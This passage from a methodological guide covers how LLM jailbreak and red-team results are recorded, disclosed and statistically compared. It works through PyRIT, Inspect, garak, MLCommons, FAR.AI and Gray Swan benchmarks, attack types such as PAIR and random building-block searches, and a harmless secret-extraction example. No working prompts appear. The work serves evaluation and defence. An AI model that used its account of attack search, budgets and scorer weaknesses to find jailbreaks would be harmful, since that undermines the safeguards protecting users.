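Until such fields exist, a team that moves results from one tool to another should keep the original files, because converting a PyRIT database or an Inspect log to a common format may discard details it has no place for. Rebuilding an attack in different software, as Jailbreak Foundry does, also requires details that none of these formats is guaranteed to record, such as default values hidden in the code.

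This table compares what the four tools normally save:

| | PyRIT | Inspect | garak | JailbreakBench archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | Database | One log file per run | Report file and a list of successful attacks | One file per attack and target |
| Configuration | Tree of components with their declared settings | Arguments of the task, model and solvers | Run configuration and settings for individual attempts | Settings that the submitting team chose to list |
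| Code version | PyRIT version | Inspect version and Git commit, if available | garak version | Depends on the submission |
| Converters | Ordered list, with text before and after the chain | No standard field | Names and settings of buffs | No standard field |
| Prompts and responses | All messages not marked as temporary | Full history of each item | Each attempt | Final prompt and response for each goal |
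| Attacker model's messages | Separate linked conversation | Saved if the attack calls the model through Inspect | No standard field | Not included |
| Scores | Value, explanation and scorer identifier for each graded message | Scores for each item and a combined result | Score for each response and detector | One verdict per goal |

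## What should a published red-team result disclose?

A tester may save every prompt and response but publish only a few settings and a percentage. Researchers have proposed lists of the minimum to publish with that percentage, and the lists differ greatly in length.

### A long list and a short one

Nguyen and colleagues list what they call a minimum record for reproduction: the goals, the target and attack settings, every attempt in order, a matched baseline, the scorer, the human labels used to check the scorer, and the variation between complete runs.

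A published result should first disclose what counted as success, which could be a policy violation, the absence of a refusal, useful help or a completed task. Nguyen and colleagues don't think one definition suits every kind of harm. Instructions for a crime may need to be correct to be useful, but a harassing letter can do harm whether or not it is accurate.

They also ask authors to explain how they averaged the results. For example, an attack might succeed on 9 of 90 fraud goals and 5 of 10 weapons goals. Its success rate is 14% if every goal counts equally and 30% if the two categories count equally.

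For human labels, they ask who the reviewers were, what instructions those reviewers received, whether they knew which attack or model had produced each response, and how they settled disagreements. To measure uncertainty, they ask for the complete run to be repeated, because drawing 100 responses to each request in a single run doesn't show how much the final rate would change in a second run.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their own study provides all of this. They print the 50 goals in the order tested and the scorer's full instructions, but they ran the experiment once and had no formal human labeling.

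Monteuuis and colleagues ask for much less. Their checklist has three entries for every attack: how many harmful verdicts in a row a prompt needed during the search, how many it needed in final scoring, and the scorer's temperature in final scoring. For Best-of-N, they add the scorer's temperature during the search. They also call for confidence intervals in their conclusion.

These entries alone wouldn't make a result repeatable. For example, the checklist omits the attempt budget, although their own Best-of-N runs could try up to 10,000 prompts per goal. They present the entries as additions to what papers already report, which is a better use for the checklist. The checklist fits on one line, so authors have little excuse for leaving it out.

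### The dispute over temperature and random seeds

The two lists differ on whether to report the target's temperature and the random seeds. Nguyen and colleagues want both recorded. Monteuuis and colleagues call them secondary and write that omitting them "rarely invalidates qualitative comparisons", because when they varied either one, the success rates changed but the ranking of attacks did not.

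This is a weak test of whether temperature matters. If each condition had 50 runs (ten prompts with five seeds each), two rates near 50% could differ by about 20 points by chance. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points.

Temperature can matter more when an attack repeats one prompt, as it did for Chouldechova and colleagues' best-of-49 rate, because the attempts then vary only through the target's sampling. All four attacks in the study write new prompts as they go, so their attempts differ even if the target always picks its most likely next word.

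The aggregation rule can reverse the effect of temperature on the measured success rate. Suppose a target always refuses one goal at temperature 0 but gives a harmful response 5% of the time at a higher temperature. If the attack succeeds when at least one of 50 independent responses is harmful, the higher temperature raises the chance of success on that goal from 0% to 92%. Suppose the target always gives a harmful response to another goal at temperature 0, but does so 95% of the time at the higher temperature. If all of ten responses must be harmful, as in the stricter rule that Monteuuis and colleagues use, the chance of success on that goal falls from 100% to 60%. A benchmark with both kinds of goal could show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the rule.

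Monteuuis and colleagues' view therefore suits a limited claim, such as a claim that PAIR beat TAP on the same small open models under the same settings. Readers need to know the temperature to interpret an absolute success rate, a comparison with another paper, or any result that counts an attack as successful if one of many attempts works. Nguyen and colleagues add that testers shouldn't rely only on temperature 0 if people normally use the model with random sampling.

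The number of runs is usually more useful than the random seed values, which readers need if they want to repeat a run on a local model. To compare two rates, readers need to know how many complete runs each team made and how much the results varied. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend averaging at least three seeds for an absolute rate.

### What each use requires

The table combines the two lists with the requirements of the four parts of an attack (prompts, target, search and scorer). "Comparing" means comparing the rates that two teams published.

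| Information | Repeating | Rescoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, with wording, source and selection rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of success | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target version, system instructions and settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker model, templates, converters and code version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attempt budget, streams and stopping rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random seed values | For local models | No | No |
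| Number of complete runs and result of each | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts as sent | For fixed prompts | For some scorers | No |
| Complete responses, including failures | No | Yes | No |
| Verdict on every attempt | No | No | Yes |
| Scorer that guides the search, with settings | For adaptive attacks | No | Yes |
| Final scorer, with settings and threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aggregation rule, exclusions and failed calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
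| Scorer's error rates against human labels | No | No | Yes |
| Result for unmodified requests | No | No | Yes |

Anyone rescoring the responses needs to know the stopping rule, because an attack that stopped early left no further responses to grade. Readers can compare two rates from the same well-tested scorer without the complete responses, but if the scorers differ, someone has to rescore the responses first.

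### An example record

In this invented test with harmless content, the tester gives the target the name of a flower and tells it to keep the name secret. The attack tries to make the target reveal the name.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | 10 flower names, list version 2, all used |
| Success | The response reveals the name |
| Target | Local 8B model, file fingerprint saved; temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9, up to 200 tokens; system instructions saved for each goal |
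| Attack | One fixed prompt asking for a riddle about the secret flower, full text saved; no attacker model or converters |
| Attempts | 3 responses per goal, no early stopping |
| Random seeds | 101, 102 and 103 for three complete runs |
| Final scorer | Exact match with the flower's name, ignoring capital letters |
| Aggregation | Any success counts; no exclusions or failed calls |
| Result | 4, 5 and 4 of 10 goals |
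| Baseline | Direct question, 3 responses per goal: 1 of 10 goals in each run |
| Human check | One person read all 90 attack responses and found no false successes and one missed success |
| Run 1, goal 7 (marigold) | Response 1 refuses; response 2 spells out "m-a-r-i-g-o-l-d"; response 3 gives a riddle without the name; all scored as failures |

The second response to goal 7 reveals the name, but the scorer misses it because of the hyphens. Because the response was saved, a reader can rescore it with a scorer that ignores punctuation, which raises the first run's result from four goals to five. If the tester had published only "40%", readers could not have found the mistake.

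### What public benchmarks disclose

In a public benchmark, these choices apply to many models at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, covers eight open-weight models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers hosted models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models, lists results for 78 model releases.

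| | MLCommons | FAR.AI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Resilience Gap: how far the share of safe responses falls under attack, in percentage points | Estimated dollars to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of a break within one attempt |
| Example | 7.57 points, averaged over all systems | $58 for Grok 4.5 | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse |
| Published | Names of models, selection rules, scoring rubric, scorer error rates, pooled results by harm and attack category | Types of attack, sampling method, reasoning levels, output limits, scorer model, thresholds and error rates | Results by model, measurement dates, chart data, log of changes |
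| Withheld | Names of attacks, attack prompts and code, scorer's models and settings, each model's results by category | Working attack prompts, full transcripts | Benchmark items |

#### MLCommons

The Resilience Gap measures how much a model's share of unsafe responses changes under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent each of eight models 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten by known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three models had a negative gap, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, but the published results can't show which.

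MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model, so the grade depends on the choice of reference as well as on the model's responses. The exception is the top grade, which requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%.

The published error rates are hard to reconcile with the results. On 859 responses labeled by people, the best scorer marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. If that rate held across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported unsafe rate of about 37.9%, twice the average that MLCommons found under attack. The labeled set must therefore have differed from the benchmark's responses. It may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to score. Publishing the scorer's error rate for each type of response would help to settle this.

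Some of the benchmark's omissions are surprising given who worked on it. The three people who wrote the short checklist did, yet MLCommons withholds the scorer's decoding procedures, which would include the temperature that the checklist asks for. Carsten Maple and Abhishek Kumar, who had argued that researchers should report the result of every attack variant, also co-authored the benchmark, yet MLCommons chose the most successful configuration of each attack and withholds the details. However, it chose them using about 15 development requests that it kept out of the final results, which avoids the bias of selecting a configuration and measuring its success on the same requests.

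#### FAR.AI

FAR.AI's dollar figure depends on how often a random search finds an attack that works widely. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, fictional settings and encodings, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one area, such as cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 were universal, or about one in 16, so the estimated cost of $58 to find one is roughly $3.70 per attack tried.

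Testing ran in three stages to save money. Each attack first had to succeed on half of eight goals in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on three-quarters of the full set of 72.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one in this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI's cost figures assume that the attacker already has its software, and they measure the difficulty of a search, not a market price. To compare them over time, readers also need the number of calls and the prices charged, because a provider's price cut could make an attack cheaper without any change in its safeguards.

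The scorer's errors also affect these figures. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the scorer had wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would need to succeed on about 98% of goals for the scorer to count 75%. In biology, where the scorer missed about a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would average only 67%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since ten attacks reached 75% in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The miss rate may also be lower for highly successful attacks, because FAR.AI chose much of the labeled sample to contain equal numbers of responses that the scorer had passed and failed. The published counts may still be too low and the prices too high, which readers can tell only because FAR.AI disclosed the error rates.

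FAR.AI's announcement describes the test conditions as identical, but the full report lists some differences. The maximum response length was 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first stage, the first two models also ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high one. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make models harder to break, so they don't think this difference favored the two strongest models. Jailbreak tests on smaller models have found that more reasoning makes them easier to break, which is a good reason to publish the reasoning level as well as the conclusion about its effect.

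A published result should state just as clearly which kinds of attack were tested. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. A model may therefore have a universal jailbreak that these tests did not find. In fact, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

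#### Gray Swan

Gray Swan's single-attempt rate is easy to understand but doesn't measure how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Publishing the outcomes for each goal over several attempts would show this, even with the wording of the goals removed.

The meaning of "attempt" also varies within the tracker. In its public red-teaming competitions, Gray Swan counts each user message as one attempt. It reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. A person who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has made ten attempts by this count, so the share of conversations with a break could be much higher than 2.8%.

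In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers paying clients reproducible transcripts and raw attempt data from private tests. This suggests that the company keeps records suitable for rescoring, but the public sees only the results.

#### Developers' own safeguards

Developers know things about a target that outside testers can't observe. Anthropic, for example, explains that it can adjust the "safety margin" of the classifiers around its models. A larger margin gives greater confidence that the classifiers will catch harmful requests, but it also blocks more harmless requests that are close to the boundary. Anthropic set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

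A published attack result would be easier to interpret and compare with others if it included the version of the classifiers, the date of any change in the margin, and the share of harmless requests blocked. The developer could provide these details without revealing the exact boundary to attackers.

### Reasons for withholding

Successful attacks are the most likely to produce responses that contain dangerous information, and rescoring requires those responses. Goals can also be sensitive. Half of FAR.AI's 360 goals are detailed technical requests, which specialists reviewed to make sure they were realistic and had few legitimate uses. FAR.AI published shortened transcripts and sent the full versions to the affected companies.

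Published test items can also lose their value. A developer could train a model to refuse them, which would improve its score without making it safer against other requests. Gray Swan says it keeps its items private for this reason. Maple, Yucel and colleagues argue that developers could likewise tune a model to satisfy a scorer whose instructions are known.

A third concern is that people will reuse working attacks. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded. For hosted models, Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well, since providers quickly patch attacks that circulate widely. They find that an attack's underlying idea transfers better than its wording, so withholding the prompt while explaining in detail why it works may protect a hosted model less than it seems to.

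These are good reasons to withhold some material, but secrecy can hide serious mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had to read the responses to the low-resource-language attack to discover that most of Vicuna's were just translations, because no aggregate result would have revealed this.

Publishers may withhold results for statistical reasons as well as for safety. MLCommons withholds each model's results by category partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can include the margins. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to publish only results that combine all the models.

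### Ways to disclose more safely

#### Restricted access

Evaluators can show sensitive material to a small group of reviewers. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. MLCommons reserves its prompts, responses, human labels and scores for authorized auditors and researchers, and one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code.

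Reviewers who receive an unredacted report can check the result properly if they also receive the underlying data. The report may explain an attack fully but still lack the thousands of responses needed to rescore it. The evaluator also chooses who gets access, and a rule that favors established researchers may exclude a capable newcomer. Evaluators could make such reviews more informative by publishing who the reviewers were, which files they received and what they recalculated.

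#### Published hashes

An evaluator can keep a file private and publish a hash of it. If an auditor later receives the file, a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. This would help resolve disputes about whether someone altered the goals, prompts or scoring instructions after seeing the results. The evaluator has to publish the hash before the run, because otherwise they could try several sets of goals and publish a hash only for the set with the most convenient result.

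Publishing a separate hash of each goal may let readers identify goals the evaluator meant to keep secret. MLCommons selected its 264 requests from a public set of about 12,000. If it published a hash of each one, anyone could hash all 12,000 and quickly find the matches. Adding a long, secret random string to each request before hashing it would prevent this, and auditors could receive the strings along with the requests. A single hash of the whole list would also be safe, because there are far too many ways to choose 264 requests from 12,000 for anyone to guess the list.

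Hashes can't show that the evaluator used the hashed file in the run or scored the responses correctly, so an auditor still needs the trace to check both.

#### Settings without prompts

Evaluators can usually publish much of the information in the table above without helping anyone write an attack, including the attempt budget, stopping rule, sampling settings, number of runs, exclusions and scorer error rates. They can also replace each goal with a code and publish the verdict on every attempt. Readers could then calculate success rates for smaller budgets, see which goals succeeded without an attack, and compare two models goal by goal.

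There is a stronger reason to withhold a scorer's instructions than its temperature or the number of verdicts per response. A developer might train a model to satisfy the instructions, but knowing that the scorer ran at temperature 0 probably wouldn't help. However, nobody can rescore the responses or repeat the attack from the settings alone.

A mistake in the MLCommons benchmark shows how much readers can learn without the prompts. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and a compressed version of the same model was one of the targets. The team noticed the overlap only after the run. It didn't name the attack, but it disclosed the overlap and calculated the largest possible effect.

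Suppose the target's unsafe rate over 11 equally weighted attacks is $R$. The overlap would matter most if the affected attack always succeeded. Removing it would then change the rate to

$$\frac{11R-1}{10} = R-\frac{1-R}{10}.$$

At a rate of 30%, for example, the correction could be at most 7 percentage points. MLCommons reports that even the largest possible correction wouldn't change the model's grade. For the next version, it plans to list every model that writes or scores attacks and check the list against the targets before the run. It will compare model files instead of the names that hosting services use, since the same model can appear under more than one name.

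## When can two success rates be compared?

Suppose one team reports that attack A succeeds on 40% of goals and another reports that attack B succeeds on 61%. Their records show that A had one attempt at each goal and B had five. A reader can see this mismatch in the records, but still has to work out whether B is the better attack.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, researchers have to generalize from these patients to future ones and accept three-year survival as the right test, although it ignores side effects and cost. Nobody would trust a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

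A success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying quantity, and the comparison that matters is between the underlying quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity by the criteria for success, the distribution of goals (the wider population of requests that a benchmark stands for) and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. If any success counts, it can be written as

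$$\alpha_K = \Pr_{g \sim D}\big[\,s(g, y_t) = 1 \ \text{for at least one } t \le K\,\big].$$

Here $g$ is a goal from the distribution $D$, $y_t$ is the target's response on attempt $t$, and $s$ equals 1 if the response really meets the criteria. Testers can't observe $s$ or all of $D$, so they use a scorer and a finite list of goals instead.

A sound comparison must meet two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the two quantities measure the same thing. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_5$ don't, and neither did the rates for Generation Exploitation and GCG, which were based on 392 responses and one response, respectively. The other is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate is a sound estimate of its own quantity. This condition fails if the scorer makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on the other's, even if the two records match in every field.

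Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that two success rates can be compared. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions without the evaluators knowing, so the same test no longer measures the same thing. Nor do the procedures always have to match. A study of toxic speech in Canada would need different test materials in English and French, but it could still apply one definition of toxic speech to both.

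The earlier paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later conditions are more useful because they allow some comparisons and help readers identify what is wrong with the others.

### Goals that break no policy

A list of goals may not represent the requests that a study is meant to test. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using ten requests for each of 16 kinds of prohibited use. For some kinds, the unmodified requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time, which could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were harmless.

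Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without naming a candidate or an issue. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. A target that refused only the clear violation and answered the other nine requests would have a success rate of 90%.

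This is one team's reading of ten requests, and the borderline cases depend on how broadly one interprets "facilitate" in the policy. But the requests are public and the team explains each decision, so readers can check them.

Harmless goals can distort a comparison even if both attacks are tested on the same goals. Suppose 20 of 100 goals are harmless and both attacks succeed on all of them. If the first attack also succeeds on 8 of the 80 harmful goals and the second on 16, their reported rates are 28% and 36%. On the harmful goals alone, the rates are 10% and 20%, so the second attack succeeds twice as often.

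Success rates for different categories are even harder to compare. A success rate of 60% on fraud and 30% on weapons may only mean that the fraud requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the rates makes more sense if the requests in each category are a sample of what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often the system fails in practice.

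### How to compare two records

A reader with two detailed records can compare them as follows:

1. State the claim. "B works better on the first attempt" and "B works better within five attempts" require different rates.
2. Keep the goals that both teams tested in the same wording. Put back any that either team excluded, and remove any that don't fit the claim.
3. Choose one attempt budget and one aggregation rule for both attacks. The budget usually can't exceed the smaller of the two.
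4. Rescore both sets of saved responses with one scorer, after checking its error rates on each attack and target.
5. Calculate both rates from the new verdicts, compare the outcomes goal by goal, and report the uncertainty in the difference.

Some mismatches are easy to repair from saved traces, but others require a new run.

| Mismatch | Can saved traces repair it? |
|---|---|
| Different goals | Yes, if enough goals appear in both lists |
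| Different attempt budgets | Usually, by cutting the longer record to the smaller budget |
| Different aggregation rules | Yes, with a verdict for every attempt |
| Different final scorers | Yes, with the complete responses |
| Different treatment of exclusions and failed calls | Yes, if the logs list them |
| Different scorers guiding the search | No, because the attack might have written other prompts |
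| One search stopped too early for the new scorer | No, because the later responses don't exist |
| Different target versions, system instructions or temperatures | No |
| No result for unmodified requests | No |

Cutting an adaptive attack's record short gives its success rate at a smaller budget if the attack would have made the same early attempts under that budget. This is true of a single stream of PAIR that revises one prompt at a time. With three parallel streams of three rounds each, a budget of three attempts could cover all of one stream or the first round of all three. Either rate can be calculated from the record, but they describe different attacks.

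If a repair isn't possible, a reader can still describe the two results separately. A new run is necessary only if the claim depends on comparing them.

### One attempt against five

Attack B's rate of 61% within five attempts is consistent with very different rates on the first attempt. If every goal is equally hard and the attempts are independent, B's chance of success per attempt, $p$, satisfies

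$$1-(1-p)^5 = 0.61, \qquad p = 1 - 0.39^{1/5} \approx 0.17.$$

On this assumption, B succeeds only 17% of the time on its first attempt, well below A's 40%. But goals are rarely equally hard, and the answer changes if they aren't:

| Assumption about B's goals | First attempt | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 17% chance per attempt | 17% | 61% |
| Half have an 80% chance and half a 5% chance | 42.5% | 61% |
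| 61% always succeed and 39% never do | 61% | 61% |

B is much worse than A in the top row, slightly better in the middle row and much better in the bottom row. The 17% is the lowest possible first-attempt rate if each goal's chance of success is the same on every attempt. An adaptive attack can have a lower rate, because its first prompt may be much weaker than its fifth.

A's success rate with five independent attempts is also uncertain. It would be about 92% if all goals were equally hard, but only 40% if A always succeeded on 40% of goals and never on the rest. So we can't tell from the totals alone which attack is better at either budget.

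A reader could calculate B's first-attempt success rate from its saved attempts. If both teams used the same 100 goals, target settings and scorer, and B succeeded on 50 of the goals at the first attempt, the reader could compare that 50% with A's 40%. Comparing the attacks at five attempts would require more runs of A.

### The uncertainty in one rate

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the rewriting attack succeeded on 32 of 50 goals against Vicuna. A different 50 goals of the same kind could have given a noticeably different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a rate $\hat p$ from $n$ goals, it runs between

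$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.64$ and $n = 50$, the middle of the interval is 0.630 and it extends 0.129 either way, giving a range of about 50% to 76%.

A simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same answer here, about 51% to 77%, but it fails when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' unmodified requests succeeded on none of the 50 goals when Llama 2 gave one response to each. For that result, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals for this reason.

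*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the simple formula for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested that formula on simulated data with up to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the Wilson interval did better on small samples. Many attack studies use 50 to 160 goals, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice for them.

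Both formulas assume that the goals are independent. Nguyen and colleagues' 50 goals were selected to avoid near-duplicates, but three are about breaking into government databases and four are about fake news. An attack that works on one goal will probably work on others about the same topic, so the 50 goals may provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent goals. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one.

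An interval also can't account for a biased scorer or a harmless goal. A precise estimate of the wrong quantity is still wrong.

### Comparing goal by goal

If two attacks are run on the same goals, a paired test is usually more informative than a comparison of their separate intervals. The test uses only the goals on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the attacks are equally good, each should succeed on about half of these goals.

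For A's 40 successes and B's 50 first-attempt successes, the goals could overlap in different ways:

| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 35 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 0.04 |
| Small overlap | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the attacks are equally good. A 15-to-5 split is fairly unlikely by chance, but a 30-to-20 split is not. Both rows have the same totals, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't run this test. Maple and colleagues point out that papers that report several variants of an attack typically leave out the goal-level overlap.

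With a large overlap in goals, there is evidence of a difference between A and B even though their separate Wilson intervals overlap (about 31% to 50% for A and 40% to 60% for B). Treating the results as unrelated gives a standard error of 7 points for the 10-point difference, while pairing them gives about 4.4 points.

Pairing helps because some goals are hard for both attacks. Miller shows that if $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the attacks' chances of success on a goal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) by

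$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive if both attacks tend to succeed on the same goals. If their successes are unrelated, as in the "small overlap" row, pairing gains nothing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang (2025) found that paired analysis of language-model evaluations can be several times more powerful. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered calculations for evaluation results.

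If two teams share only some goals, a statistical model can also use the goals they don't share. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and separate the sources of variation in a benchmark result. In red teaming, such a model could adjust for one team having chosen harder goals, if the two lists share enough goals to put all the goals on a common scale.

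Readers should also count the comparisons in a paper. Eight attacks form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 1.4 false differences on average.

### Why repeated responses are not repeated runs

Nguyen and colleagues describe their 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests as one experiment, not 100 repetitions of it. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent would make the result look far too precise. In an extreme case, where half the requests always succeed and half never do, the success rate is 50%. Its standard error would be 0.7 percentage points if the responses were independent, but they cover only 50 requests, so the correct figure is about 7 points.

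Responses in an adaptive attack depend on each other even more directly. In PAIR, for example, one poor idea can spoil a whole stream, and only a new run restarts the search.

Some random choices affect every goal in a run. If an attack optimizes one suffix and adds it to all 100 requests, a lucky suffix would raise the success rate on many goals at once. Neither a Wilson interval nor a paired test on that single run would show that luck was responsible. Measuring this variation requires repeating the complete run, including the search for the suffix, and reporting each run's rate.

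With several complete runs of both attacks, testers can average each goal's results across runs, subtract one attack's average from the other's, and calculate the uncertainty from how much these differences vary between goals. More runs make each goal's average more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of goals. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Taking four samples per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and even unlimited samples would remove only two-thirds of the original variance.

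### Predicting success at a larger budget

If one team made 100 attempts per goal and another made 1,000, a reader can compare them by cutting the longer record to 100 attempts per goal. Predicting what the shorter run would have found at 1,000 is harder. Feng and colleagues developed SABER to do this. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the chances across goals follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

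Under these assumptions, the share of goals that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The prediction for $N$ attempts from $n$ attempts is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_N = 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\hat\alpha$ comes from the number of successes on each goal. It is small if many goals have a tiny chance of success, and the success rate then rises slowly with more attempts. (One passage in the paper reverses this relationship.) For example, if 70% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha = 0.4$, the share still unsuccessful should fall from 30% to about 12% by 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of about 88%.

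The team tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two scorers, making 12 combinations. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the actual rates, then predicted success at 1,000 attempts from random samples of 100. On average, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which treats each goal's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points, partly because it assumes that a goal with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed. These are three of the results:

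| Attack, target and scorer | Actual | Naive prediction | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as scorer | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Trained suffix generator, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |

SABER's largest error, about 6 points, is in the top row. Half of the 12 actual rates were above 97%, where there is little room to overestimate, so the average error may make the method look more accurate than it would be on stronger targets. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous than predicting too high because it makes a target look safer than it is.

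The beta distribution passed the team's tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, but it implies that every goal will eventually succeed. If a filter always blocks some requests, the true rate levels off below 100%, while SABER's prediction keeps rising. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes a share of unbreakable goals, but 100 attempts may not be enough to estimate that share. A goal with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will probably look unbreakable after 100 attempts, because it has about a 90% chance of never succeeding in that many. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

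The method predicts the scorer's results, including its false positives. With random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one scorer and 88.0% under the other. An accurate forecast of either rate doesn't show which rate is correct. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it can't be used for PAIR or other attacks that learn from earlier responses.

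SABER couldn't predict attack A's five-attempt success rate from its one-attempt record either. The prediction depends on how the chance of success varies between goals, and a single attempt per goal reveals only the average.
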